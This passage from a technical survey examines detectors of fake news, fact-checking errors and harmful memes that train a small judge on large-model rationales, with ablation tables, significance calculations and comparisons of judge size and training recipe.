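The predicted usefulness and the weight both come from the same vector. Training on the usefulness prediction should therefore make that vector a better basis for the weight, even though the prediction doesn't set the weight directly.

One fake report said that China had donated 2,000 test kits to Japan and that the US military had diverted them to the American mainland. Both of GPT-3.5's rationales judged it real, partly because its style was compact and clear, but ARG still labelled it fake. Hu and colleagues found that rationales praising a compact style had often come with wrong verdicts in the training data, and ARG had apparently learned to discount that praise. ARG had no such pattern to use for a false post about entry controls in part of Shenzhen. Both rationales again favoured "real", and ARG labelled the post real.

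This behaviour is useful, but it depends on how one generator writes. A different model might word its praise of compact style differently, or include it only when the report is genuine.

ARG reached a macro-F1 of 0.784 in Chinese and 0.790 in English, compared with 0.753 and 0.765 for BERT without rationales. Simply joining the features of the news item and the rationales, without the interaction or the weights, gave 0.767 and 0.777, about half of the gain. When Hu and colleagues left out the usefulness exercise, scores fell by only 0.003 and 0.008.

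### Running without the large model

Hu and colleagues used distillation to train a small model, ARG-D, to imitate ARG without rationales. ARG-D starts with ARG's news encoder and classifier. A new module learns to produce, from the news item alone, the vector f that ARG computes with the rationales. The training loss adds the squared difference between the two vectors to the usual loss on the label.

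ARG-D scored 0.771 and 0.778, keeping a little over half of ARG's advantage over plain BERT. It has no rationale to show users and can't get information from GPT-3.5 about a new event.

Hu and colleagues also tested a mixed system, in which ARG-D handled most items and the full ARG handled only those on which ARG-D was least confident. Sending 23% of the items to the full ARG was enough to match its score of 0.784, which would save more than three quarters of the calls to GPT-3.5. They appear to have found this share on the test data, so a developer would need to set the confidence threshold on separate data and might not do quite as well.

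### Adding the large model's confidence

A preliminary verdict is all or nothing, but a large model can also give a confidence level. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) pass this confidence to the judge as a number. They prompt GPT-4o in two roles, one to look for contradictions and signs of editing within the video, and the other to search the web for evidence. Neither role is assigned a label to argue for, and each produces written reasoning and a probability that the video is fake.

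A small judge reads both chains of reasoning together with the video's text, selected frames and the search results. It produces a raw score, or logit, for "real" and another for "fake". The system then adds the checkers' confidence to the score for "fake":

fake score = judge's fake score + γ × ½ [ln(p1 / (1 − p1)) + ln(p2 / (1 − p2))]

Here p1 and p2 are the checkers' probabilities. The logarithms convert them to log-odds, which are on the same scale as the judge's scores. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The factor γ starts at 1, and training adjusts it.

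If the checkers give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, which average 1.30. Suppose the judge's own scores are 1.0 for "real" and 0.2 for "fake", which give a 31% probability that the video is fake. With γ at 1, adding this average to the fake score raises it to 1.50 and the probability to 62%, so the judge's answer changes from "real" to "fake".

Log-odds grow very quickly near certainty. Luo and colleagues cap the probabilities at 0.999999, where the log-odds are 13.8. If both checkers' probabilities reached the cap and γ stayed near 1, the judge could hardly ever overrule them. A lower cap is probably better for a large model that tends to answer "100%".

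The system was 85.6% accurate on FakeSV, a set of Chinese videos, and 86.6% on FakeTT, a set of English ones. Without the added confidence, it scored 82.3% and 81.9%.

Luo and colleagues warn that the judge can fail when both checkers make the same mistake, but across their two test sets it corrected 121 of the 150 wrong answers on which the checkers agreed. It also overturned 45 of the 412 answers that both checkers got right. The source of the corrections is less clear. Luo and colleagues chose a trained judge partly because it can learn patterns specific to a dataset, such as turns of phrase or features of one platform. Corrections based on such patterns may not carry over to videos from other sources.

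### When training and use don't match

The choice of training data affected CRAVE much more than the arrangement of its input did. Zheng and colleagues trained one judge on rationales written from gold evidence and another on rationales written from passages that CRAVE's own search found. The table compares the accuracy of the two judges, in per cent, with that of the large model's preliminary verdict.

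| Judge | HOVER, two-hop | HOVER, three-hop | HOVER, four-hop | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on gold evidence | 77.89 | 75.90 | 72.86 | 93.55 |
| Trained on gold, tested on retrieved evidence | 64.56 | 58.40 | 57.07 | 66.63 |
| Trained and tested on retrieved evidence | 69.80 | 69.63 | 65.83 | 74.95 |
| No judge, preliminary verdict from retrieved evidence | 68.12 | 57.09 | 58.42 | 69.37 |

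On two-hop claims, the judge trained on gold evidence lost 13.3 points when it was given retrieved passages instead. Training on retrieved passages recovered 5.2 of those points. Roughly all of the remaining 8.1 come from the worse evidence, and retraining the judge can't recover them. On three-hop claims, the mismatch between training and use accounts for most of the loss, 11.2 of 17.5 points.

The last row makes the mismatch look even worse, because on three of the four sets the judge trained on gold evidence was less accurate than the verdict it received as a hint. A developer who trained the judge on gold evidence and then deployed it with a search engine would have done better on those sets by using the hint alone.

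A likely reason is the argument from missing evidence. When the evidence is complete, this argument is a good sign that the claim is false. But after a failed search, the generator may use it against a true claim, as L-Defense did with the report about the lions. A judge trained only on complete evidence has not been trained to tell these two cases apart.

Zheng and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of evidence, and they recommend training on gold evidence first, then on a mixture of 80% retrieved and 20% gold. On two-hop claims, this gave 75.58% with gold evidence and 69.36% with retrieved evidence, a good compromise for a system that will receive both kinds. For a system that always has to search for its evidence, training on retrieved passages alone was better on all four sets, by 0.4 to 3.3 points.

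Zheng and colleagues list an accuracy of 84.68% on FEVEROUS with retrieved passages for a judge trained on gold evidence and then only on retrieved evidence, but this may be a misprint for 74.68%. The other judges trained on at least some retrieved evidence all scored between 72.5% and 75.0% there, including one whose second stage differed only by containing 5% gold evidence. The paper gives 74.95% as CRAVE's main result on the same set and doesn't discuss the higher figure. The same recipe also brought no comparable gain on HOVER. The 84.68% figure is therefore not a good reason to choose a training method.

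### Keeping up with new events

The items also change over time. In *Lifelong Evolution*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on posts about five news events in chronological order, from the unrest in Ferguson to the Germanwings plane crash. The detectors had labels for only a fifth of the posts on each event. Their RoBERTa-based judge reads each post with background from Wikipedia and a rationale from Llama 3 8B. They update Llama 3 with facts about each new event before it writes rationales, so the judge has to keep adapting to a changed generator.

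A judge that trains only on the latest event tends to forget the earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues counter this with two additions to the loss:

L = L(new event) + 1.0 × L(replay) + 0.4 × L(distillation)

The replay term is the ordinary loss on stored examples from past events. The system keeps at most 400 of these examples. The distillation term penalises the new judge when its probabilities on them differ from the previous judge's.

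After the last event, the updated system was 82.5% accurate on posts from all five events, while ARG, retrained each time on all the past training data, reached 83.2%. On a second dataset, the updated system reached 88.2% and ARG 87.4%. Updating with a small memory thus did about as well as full retraining. Unlike ARG, however, the updated system also chose which posts people should label and used its own confident predictions as extra training data, so replay alone might not be enough.

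### A checklist for training

These results, and the ways in which the systems can go wrong, suggest four rules for a developer who trains a judge.

- Use the same generator for training and for new items, with the same prompt, length limit and search method. The preliminary verdicts should come from the same process too. If the developer fine-tunes the large model on the judge's training items, its verdicts on those items will be unusually accurate, and the judge will learn to follow them too closely.
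- Split the data by source, so that the test measures performance on new material. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates and split their news by date, because a judge can otherwise score well by recognising stories from its training data. For memes, all versions of one picture should stay on the same side of the split.
- Train with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training, and report the spread. On the Germanwings posts, Zhou and colleagues' system scored 82.2% with a spread of 1.1 points either way, and ARG scored 81.6% with a spread of 1.6. A single run of each could easily have put them in the opposite order.
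- Retrain the judge whenever the generator changes, including when a provider updates a hosted model. Luo and colleagues' design worked nearly as well with Qwen3-VL-Plus as with GPT-4o on the Chinese videos (85.1% against 85.6%), but it lost 2.3 points on the English ones. The developer should set aside enough labelled items for retraining. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on the five news events, ARG's accuracy was 74.0% with labels for 5% of the posts, or about 290, and 83.2% with labels for 20%.

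## Measuring what the rationales and the judge each add

When a rationale-reading judge does well, its accuracy could come from the judge's training on labels, from the rationales or from the preliminary verdict. To tell these apart, a developer has to run ablations, which are reruns of the system with one part removed. Five versions cover the main possibilities:

- the full system
- the small judge without rationales, to measure what training on labels achieves on its own
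- the large model as the final judge, to measure what the small judge adds
- the small judge with only one rationale, to measure what the opposing argument adds
- the small judge with both rationales but no preliminary verdict, to measure what the hint adds

The developer should test all five versions on the same items and retrain the judge for each one. A judge trained on rationales may fail without them simply because its input has changed.

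### ExplainHM

Lin and colleagues tested all five versions, and a few others, on Harm-C (memes about COVID-19), Harm-P (memes about US politics) and FHM (Facebook's hateful memes). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Version | Harm-C | Harm-P | FHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.00 | 90.73 | 75.60 |
| No rationales | 83.33 | 88.17 | 73.60 |
| Both rationales in a fixed order, no preliminary verdict | 85.59 | 88.44 | 71.40 |
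| Only the rationale LLaVA preferred | 85.59 | 89.38 | 73.40 |
| Only the rationale for "harmless" | 85.31 | 88.75 | 72.60 |
| Only the rationale for "harmful" | 82.20 | 89.06 | 70.60 |
| Both rationales, with a caption instead of the image | 83.90 | 88.44 | 72.80 |
| LLaVA as final judge, after reading both rationales | 58.19 | 56.11 | 57.00 |
| LLaVA alone | 50.28 | 49.84 | 51.20 |

Most of the small judge's accuracy comes from training on labels. Without any rationales, it was 17 to 32 points more accurate than LLaVA after reading both rationales. The rationales and the preliminary verdict together added 3.7 points on Harm-C, 2.6 on Harm-P and 2.0 on FHM.

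Lin and colleagues point out that accuracy fell whichever part they removed. They don't stress that on FHM the judge did worse with both rationales in a fixed order than with no rationales, by 2.2 points, or 11 of 500 memes. The rationales raised accuracy on FHM only when their order followed LLaVA's verdict, so the gain depended on a hint that was only slightly more accurate than chance.

Results were mixed on the other two datasets, Harm-C and Harm-P. On Harm-C, rationales in a fixed order accounted for 2.3 of the 3.7 points gained. On Harm-P, they added 0.3 points when the harmless rationale came first and 2.0 when the harmful one came first.

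With only the rationale for "harmful", the judge scored 1.1 points lower on Harm-C and 3.0 lower on FHM than with no rationales. Lin and colleagues suggest that the harmless rationale matters more because harmless memes are more common in the training data, where they outnumber harmful ones by about 1.8 to 1 in both datasets. Harm-P is almost evenly split, and there the harmful rationale did better than the harmless one. That fits their explanation, but the difference is only about one meme.

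In ExplainHM, the opposing argument seems to help somewhat. Adding it to the rationale LLaVA preferred raised accuracy by 1.4 points on Harm-C and Harm-P and by 2.2 on FHM. LLaVA's rationales could not replace the image, since a judge with both rationales and a caption instead of the image did about as well as one with the image and no rationales.

GPT-3.5 was a stronger judge than LLaVA, but reading the rationales didn't always make it more accurate. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 62.0% on FHM and from 59.9% to 62.1% on Harm-P, but fell from 70.1% to 68.1% on Harm-C. The small judge, when given GPT-3.5's rationales and verdicts, was 15 to 28 points more accurate than GPT-3.5 was after reading the rationales.

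### CRAVE

Zheng and colleagues ran similar ablations on factual claims. In the version without rationales, the small judge receives the claim and the evidence passages but no preliminary verdict. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with gold evidence and then with passages retrieved by CRAVE.

| Evidence | Version | HOVER, two-hop | HOVER, three-hop | HOVER, four-hop | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
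| Gold | Full system | 77.89 | 75.90 | 72.86 | 93.55 |
| Gold | No rationales | 70.43 | 68.09 | 70.27 | 92.64 |
| Gold | Large model as final judge | 73.09 | 62.65 | 59.10 | 82.53 |
| Retrieved | Full system | 69.80 | 69.63 | 65.83 | 74.95 |
| Retrieved | No rationales | 46.27 | 52.73 | 49.18 | 47.73 |
| Retrieved | Large model as final judge | 68.12 | 57.09 | 58.42 | 69.37 |

With gold evidence on FEVEROUS, the large model's rationales added less than one point, because the small judge could already compare the right passages with the claim. The rationales added much more on two-hop and three-hop claims (7.5 and 7.8 points), where the judge has to combine facts from several passages.

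With retrieved evidence but no rationales, the judge fell to between 46% and 53%, which is near or below chance on a two-way question. Zheng and colleagues blame noise in the passages, which a large model can filter out but a small one can't. Length is another possible cause, because the passages that CRAVE collects can easily exceed RoBERTa's 512-token limit. If the decisive sentence falls beyond that limit, RoBERTa never receives it, and the judge will fail however well it handles noise.

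Noise alone can reduce accuracy. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.8, which can take in far more than 512 tokens, checked 63 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. It was 87.3% accurate with gold evidence, 81.0% with no evidence and 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search. Given the 81.0% accuracy without evidence, a current large model that gets only the claim could also serve as a baseline for any fact-checking system.

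The scores below 50% are still suspicious. A judge given useless input should score about 50%, so this one had probably learned something in training that was wrong for the test set, such as a different balance of labels. Other small models did better with retrieved passages. DeBERTaV3-NLI, fine-tuned on 885,242 examples of whether one text supports another, scored 68.7% on two-hop claims without help from a large model, only 1.1 points below CRAVE. It used a different search method, and it trailed CRAVE by 9 to 16 points on the other sets, so the rationales may well help there. But the ablation makes the rationales look more valuable than a comparison with a well-trained baseline would.

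Another test would replace the two rationales with a neutral summary of the passages, written by the large model and of the same total length, and train the judge on that. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would come from condensing the evidence rather than from arguing for each label, and one call to the large model would be enough instead of two.

Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the search. Skipping the step that identifies unnamed people and things lowered scores by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and searching with the whole claim instead of looking up each person or thing reduced them by 0.3 to 1.6. Replacing the opening paragraphs of each article with five sentences chosen by keyword lowered scores by about 2 points on HOVER and 9 on FEVEROUS. The drop on FEVEROUS was far larger than the gain from adding rationales to gold evidence on that dataset.

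### Checking a gain against sampling error

Many of these differences amount to a few items, and a different sample of test items might have reversed them. The standard error measures how much an accuracy figure would typically vary between test sets of the same size:

standard error = √(p (1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. ExplainHM's accuracy on Harm-C was 87% on 354 memes, so the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 354) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. About 95% of the time, the measured figure will be within two standard errors of the true one. The true accuracy could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 83.5% to 90.5%.

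To compare two systems, a rough method is to combine their standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Without rationales, the judge's standard error on Harm-C was 2.0 points, so the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points. The gain of 3.7 points is 1.4 times that, less than the factor of about two that researchers usually require.

This method is too cautious, because it treats the two results as if they came from different memes. In fact both versions saw the same ones, and a test set with many hard memes would lower both scores. A paired test removes this shared variation by counting only the memes on which the two versions disagree. If the full system alone is right on b memes and the other version alone is right on c, then

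z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is conventionally significant. The full system got 13 more memes right on Harm-C than the judge without rationales. If the count was 20 to 7, z is 2.5, which is good evidence of a real gain. If it was 40 to 27, z is 1.6, which is not. Both counts would produce exactly the same accuracies.

The table applies both methods. Because the papers don't give b and c, the last column shows the largest number of disagreements at which the result would still be significant.

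| Comparison | Difference in points | Difference in items | Standard error, unpaired | Disagreements allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C, full system against no rationales | +3.7 | +13 | 2.7 | 43 |
| Harm-P, full system against no rationales | +2.6 | +9 | 2.3 | 21 |
| FHM, full system against no rationales | +2.0 | +10 | 2.8 | 26 |
| FHM, fixed order against no rationales | −2.2 | −11 | 2.8 | 31 |
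| FHM, full system against fixed order | +4.2 | +21 | 2.8 | 113 |
| FEVEROUS with gold evidence, full CRAVE against no rationales | +0.9 | +27 | 0.7 | 189 |

None of these differences reaches two standard errors by the unpaired method. ExplainHM's lead over Pro-Cap, the best earlier system in Lin and colleagues' comparison, is smaller still, at 2.0, 1.4 and 0.7 points. But the small judge's lead over LLaVA is at least six standard errors on every dataset. With gold evidence, CRAVE's gains from rationales are four standard errors on two-hop claims and five on three-hop claims.

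Across the three meme datasets combined, the full system got 32 more memes right than the judge without rationales, out of 1,209. That difference is 1.7 standard errors even by the cautious method, so the combination of rationales and hint probably helps. Without the hint, the gains and losses cancel out. When the rationales were in a fixed order, the judge got two fewer memes right in total with the harmless one first and the same number with the harmful one first. ExplainHM therefore provides almost no evidence that rationales alone make a small judge more accurate.

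These calculations account for the choice of test items but not for variation between random seeds. Lin and colleagues describe their results as averages over ten runs, but all their accuracies on FHM are multiples of 0.2 points, which is one meme in 500. Averages of ten runs would usually fall between those multiples. The figures therefore probably come from single runs, which would make the small differences even less certain.

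A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by publishing each version's prediction for every test item. Anyone could then run the paired test.

### People as judges

In Lin and colleagues' study, ten English speakers judged 50 harmful and 50 harmless memes from the three datasets. Their average accuracy rose from 58.50% to 77.52% when they had a rationale for each side.

The gain of 19 points is too large to be explained by the choice of memes. It is 2.9 standard errors by the unpaired method, even if the ten people's answers are counted as one person's. LLaVA gained only 6 to 8 points from reading both rationales, so people seem to have been better than LLaVA at telling which of its arguments was right.

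But the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rationales and how much from seeing the memes a second time, because no group looked at them again without rationales. On a second look, people may notice a visual detail or remember a reference they missed. A better design would split the people into two groups and the memes into two halves. Each group would see one half with rationales and the other half without, so nobody would see a meme twice.

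The study also had no condition with a single rationale or with neutral background information. The participants may have needed only to know who was in the picture, in which case a caption might have helped as much as two opposing arguments. They may also have learned from the rationales how broadly the datasets define "harmful", which would raise their agreement with the labels without improving their understanding of the memes.

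Lin and colleagues don't report how much the ten people differed. Some answers also appear to be missing, since ten people labelling 100 memes each would give an average that is a multiple of 0.1%, and the reported average is 77.52%. The result is encouraging for content moderators, but it needs repeating with a control group.

### Whether the lead over large models survives

The large models in ExplainHM's ablations, LLaVA-13B and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old. *Read as You See* (Pan, Quan and colleagues, 2025) compared newer models, both prompted and fine-tuned, on the same three datasets, and *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did so on FHM. The table combines their figures with ExplainHM's, in per cent.

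| System | Harm-C | Harm-P | FHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 70.90 | 65.35 | 67.60 |
| GPT-4o with the labels of similar memes (LoReHM) | 74.54 | – | 70.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with written guidelines (U-CoT+) | 83.62 | 65.35 | 72.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, prompted as an agent (ALARM) | – | – | 75.80 |
| ExplainHM | 87.00 | 90.73 | 75.60 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned (LMM-RGCL) | 88.10 | 91.60 | 82.10 |

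ExplainHM no longer leads prompted models on FHM. Without fine-tuning, ALARM, which has a large open model summarise lessons from its own experience, got one more meme right than ExplainHM. Prompted models are well ahead on MAMI, another dataset, which contains misogynous memes. *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 80.8% there when given a few solved examples, compared with 73.7% for ExplainHM.

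Trained models still lead on Harm-C and Harm-P. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) found that trained meme classifiers still outperformed state-of-the-art large models on Harm-C, at a much lower cost. On Harm-P, the gap in the table is about 25 points, and newer prompting methods haven't closed it. *SyRHM* (2026), which helps a model look up associations before it answers, reached 60.3%.

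Some of the large models' errors occur because the models aren't given the annotators' labelling criteria. Pan and colleagues wrote short guidelines for each dataset after studying its definitions and some sample memes. They then gave Qwen2.5-14B, a text-only model, a description of each meme. Adding the guidelines raised its accuracy on Harm-C from 59.6% to 83.6%, slightly above ExplainHM's judge without rationales. On Harm-P, accuracy rose by only 5 points. Pan and colleagues describe the labels there as highly subjective and dependent on the target of the meme, so a few written rules may not capture them. A fair comparison should give the large model the labelling rules, because a human moderator would have them.

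Overall accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of errors a model makes. *AHA-Memes* (2026) reports that prompted models missed many hateful Arabic memes, while a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B found about two thirds of them. For a platform that mainly wants to catch hateful posts, that difference may matter more than a few points of accuracy. Safety filters are also a practical obstacle to comparing models. Xu and colleagues left out closed models such as OpenAI's because the filters may block answers about very harmful memes.

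A fine-tuned model's advantage depends on having labels from the same source as the memes it judges. Pan and colleagues report that LMM-RGCL fell from 91.6% to 67.3% on Harm-P, and from 82.1% to 69.3% on FHM, when it was trained on other data, even with similar memes to consult. Those scores were close to GPT-4o-mini's. A developer without labelled examples of the memes in question would therefore gain little from a trained judge.

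Rationale-reading judges now face more serious competition from trained models that don't use per-label rationales. LMM-RGCL beat ExplainHM by 6.5 points on FHM. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, reached 82.0% on FHM with a model that writes its own reasoning, which also gives users an explanation. On Harm-C, Sharma and Patil's classifier scored 88.0% without a large model at any stage. It uses frozen CLIP features and learns to match individual words with parts of the image, because a meme's meaning often depends on a small detail. Its score is within sampling error of ExplainHM's 87.0%, but it doesn't need two rationales and a preliminary verdict for every meme.

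These comparisons show that ExplainHM's small gain from rationales is less than developers have since gained from better models and training. They can't show that rationales are useless, because the base models differ and none of the comparisons tested a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B with two opposing rationales as input.

### When rationales help classification

Research suggests that training a model to write rationales can interfere with learning labels. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained Qwen1.5 models on Chinese tasks such as detecting an author's stance and sorting texts by topic. They compared training on labels alone with several ways of adding rationales. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 88.5% with labels alone, 84.4% when it learned to write a rationale after the label, and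 80.0% when it wrote the rationale first.

One reason is that training averages the loss over all tokens. If a label takes up two tokens and its rationale 98, the label contributes only 2% of the average, so the model mostly learns to write rationales. To fix this, Shi and colleagues averaged the label loss and the rationale loss separately, then added the two. This was the only method that consistently beat training on labels alone. It raised accuracy to 88.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.4% to 77.0% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

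They also looked at cases where the model was right when it answered directly and wrong when it reasoned first. Most of the errors were misunderstandings of the text rather than faulty logic. These tasks often depend on one key phrase, and a model that analyses the whole text has more chances to misread something.

Xu and colleagues found the same conflict with memes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on FHM and got 72.2% with labels alone but 67.0% when the model had to explain each meme before labelling it. Their method, ProKDA, separates the two tasks. The model first learns to write background explanations, then trains on labels alone, and finally gets extra training on the memes it classifies with the least confidence. ProKDA reached 80.2%, though the extra training may account for part of that gain.

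A small judge that only reads rationales doesn't have this problem with the loss, because it outputs just the label. But the rationales can still distract it. In a study of emotionally rewritten fake news, Guo and colleagues compared a detector without explanations, the same detector with GPT-4o explanations, and a version with a gate that learns how much of the explanation to let through. They tested all three on 1,500 articles from the LUN dataset, each rewritten in four emotional tones, and averaged the results over ten runs.

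Adding explanations without the gate lowered accuracy in all four tones, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. With the gate, accuracy was 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than without explanations. The gated version also had an extra training objective that matched each article with its explanation, so the gate may not account for the whole gain. Like ExplainHM's results on FHM, these results suggest that a judge may need help weighting a text before the text is useful.

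## Choosing the size of the judge

A larger judge can store more facts and may follow an argument better, but it needs more computation and can memorise a few thousand labelled examples instead of learning from them. The most direct evidence on this trade-off comes from ExplainHM, for which Lin and colleagues trained the judge at three sizes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Parameters | Harm-C | Harm-P | FHM |
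|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | about 80 million | 88.42 | 90.08 | 71.40 |
| Flan-T5-base | about 250 million | 87.00 | 90.73 | 75.60 |
| Flan-T5-large | about 780 million | 86.44 | 91.56 | 75.80 |

Accuracy fell with size on Harm-C and rose with size on Harm-P, but the best and worst sizes differed by only seven of 354 memes on Harm-C and about five of 355 on Harm-P. The gap between small and base on FHM is larger, at 21 of 500 memes, or 1.5 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. The gap would be significant in a paired test if the two judges disagreed on at most 113 memes, but Lin and colleagues don't report how many they disagreed on.

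Across all three datasets, the small judge got about 990 of 1,209 memes right, the base judge 1,008 and the large judge 1,010. The large judge has three times as many parameters as the base judge but got about two more memes right.

On FHM, the judge's size mattered at least as much as the rationales. The base judge scored 73.6% without any rationales, higher than the small judge with them, so a developer could have dropped the generator and moved up one size without lowering the score. This isn't a general rule, because the same swap on Harm-C would have lowered the score by five points.

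The amount of training data may explain the pattern, since extra parameters may help only when there are enough examples to train them. FHM has 8,500 training memes, while Harm-C has 3,013 and Harm-P has 3,020. But Harm-C and Harm-P show opposite trends despite being almost the same size, and on FHM the large model got only one more meme right than the base model. Training each model size once on 3,000 FHM memes and once on all 8,500 would be a better test than comparing datasets, which also differ in subject, difficulty and labelling rules.

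The learning rate is another complication, because Lin and colleagues list one for each dataset, and a rate that suits the base model may not suit the other two.

They conclude that ExplainHM doesn't depend heavily on the judge's size. As a further check, they replaced T5 with RoBERTa-large, the model behind the earlier system Pro-Cap. This version still beat all the earlier systems on Harm-C and FHM and was competitive on Harm-P. Their conclusion seems fair for judges of 80 to 780 million parameters, but they didn't test a judge with several billion.

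### Compact judges on other tasks

Recent studies of small judges cover a wider range of sizes, though none of these judges weighs rationales for opposing labels. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned EuroBERT, an encoder with 210 million parameters, to decide whether a model's answer matches the correct one, using about a million examples labelled by a larger model. EuroBERT was about as accurate as the best prompted judges they tried, which were up to 70 times larger. The prompted judges improved little beyond about 10 billion parameters.

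EuroBERT did best on tasks covered by its training data. It beat Gemma 3 12B by 1.2 points on HotpotQA and 8.2 points on SQuAD, two reading-comprehension sets that had supplied training questions. Gemma led by 1.8 points on CoQA and 4.3 points on DROP, which had not supplied any. A small judge may therefore need more labelled examples, or new ones more often, to keep up with a large judge as the material it judges changes. This task is also much easier than choosing between rationales, because the judge sees the correct answer.

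The type of model can matter more than its size. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which generates text and has about three times as many parameters as EuroBERT. Given the same amount of training computation, Qwen3-0.6B was less accurate than EuroBERT on 12 of 15 tests.

Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, compared a compact fine-tuned model, Qwen3-1.7B, with commercial models on a task where people often disagree. The models scored answers to questions about the Singapore Prison Service on six criteria, including accuracy and clarity. People had scored each of 679 answers twice. Wang and Lee measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The fine-tuned model reached 0.577, while the best commercial model, GPT-5-mini, reached 0.246 when prompted without examples.

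Some of that lead may come from a flaw in the test. Wang and Lee enlarged their data with reworded and reordered copies of the prompts before splitting it into training and test sets, so near-copies of test items could have been in the training data. A version trained without these copies scored 0.430, a safer figure that is still well above GPT-5-mini's. The comparison shows how much a model can gain from learning the scorers' standards, which the commercial models had to infer from a written rubric.

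A threshold can easily distort a comparison between encoders of different sizes. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, trained ModernBERT encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters to detect harmful content in exchanges with chatbots. On 42,899 test exchanges, the smaller encoder had the higher F1 score, 0.547 against 0.449, but it missed 42.2% of the harmful items, while the larger one missed only 14.6%. The larger encoder's F1 was lower because it raised many more false alarms.

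The difference may come mostly from the models' different thresholds. Jeon and colleagues also report the probability that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. This probability was 0.939 for the smaller encoder and 0.929 for the larger. A developer comparing sizes should therefore set the thresholds so that both judges flag the same share of harmless items, and then compare how many harmful items each one misses.

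Both encoders had higher F1 scores than the 12-billion-parameter safety classifier Llama Guard 4 (0.385) and a judge built on Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.319). A judge that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the protocol of the safety benchmark AILuminate scored much higher (0.767). All these scores need caution because the true labels described the users' prompts, not the responses the judges assessed. A judge could lose points for correctly passing a harmless reply to a harmful request.

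### The training recipe

Two judges of the same size can also behave very differently because of how their developers trained them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges pairs of answers to the same question and showed each pair in both orders. A judge was inconsistent on a pair if its two verdicts differed. The harder of their two test sets contains one model's six answers to each of 650 questions, so the answers are close in quality. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent pairs for two families of fine-tuned judges and the Qwen2.5 models they started from.

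| Judge | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before judge training | 68.7 | 81.5 |
| M-Prometheus | 49.0 | 52.8 |
| JudgeLRM | 75.7 | 64.3 |

At 3 billion parameters, the M-Prometheus recipe cut inconsistency by 29%, while the JudgeLRM recipe raised it by 10%. This difference is much larger than the one between the two sizes of M-Prometheus, where the smaller judge was slightly more consistent. Feng and colleagues suspect that JudgeLRM's training data contains biased judgments and that the smaller model overfitted to them. If so, a small judge needs cleaner training data than a large one.

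M-Prometheus-3B had the best of these results, but it was barely more consistent than a judge choosing at random, which would be inconsistent on 50% of pairs. Inconsistency rates far above 50% suggest that a judge often favours one position, whichever answer is there. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

A developer can swap the order of the two rationales to run the same check on a judge that reads rationales. This doesn't work if the order conveys the preliminary verdict, as in ExplainHM.

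### Training very little of a large model

Instead of fine-tuning a small model, a developer can keep a large one frozen and train a tiny classifier on its internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, call this a readout. They tested it on Mistral-Small-24B, which has 24 billion parameters and had to pick the better of two answers. The method has three steps:

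1. The model reads the question and both answers, once in each order.
2. At every layer, the model's own output stage turns the activations at the point where the verdict is due into a provisional preference for one of the answers. Averaging over the two orders cancels any preference for a position.
3. A logistic regression, trained on human labels, combines the provisional preferences.

In symbols,

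P(first answer is better) = σ(b + w1 v1 + ... + wL vL)

where v1 to vL are the preferences at the L layers, w1 to wL are trained weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a probability. The readout has 41 parameters, which fits one weight for each of the model's 40 layers plus the constant.

Mukherjee and Sitaram trained the readout on 3,349 labelled pairs and used the same pairs to fine-tune all of the model's parameters. On 590 test pairs, the readout was 75.3% accurate, the untuned model 70.0% and the fine-tuned model 65.9%. The fine-tuned model did worse than the untuned one because of a safety benchmark, where fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 56.9%. On the remaining pairs, the fine-tuned model was 71.5% accurate, compared with 69.0% for the untuned model and 78.1% for the readout.

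This result doesn't show that readouts beat fine-tuning in general, and Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim that it does. They used one standard fine-tuning recipe without adjusting its settings, and note that a better-tuned recipe might avoid the drop on safety. Fine-tuning did better than the readout in another of their comparisons, where each method got 256 labels. There they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. LoRA averaged 72.4%, compared with 63.4% for the readout and 55.0% for the untuned judges.

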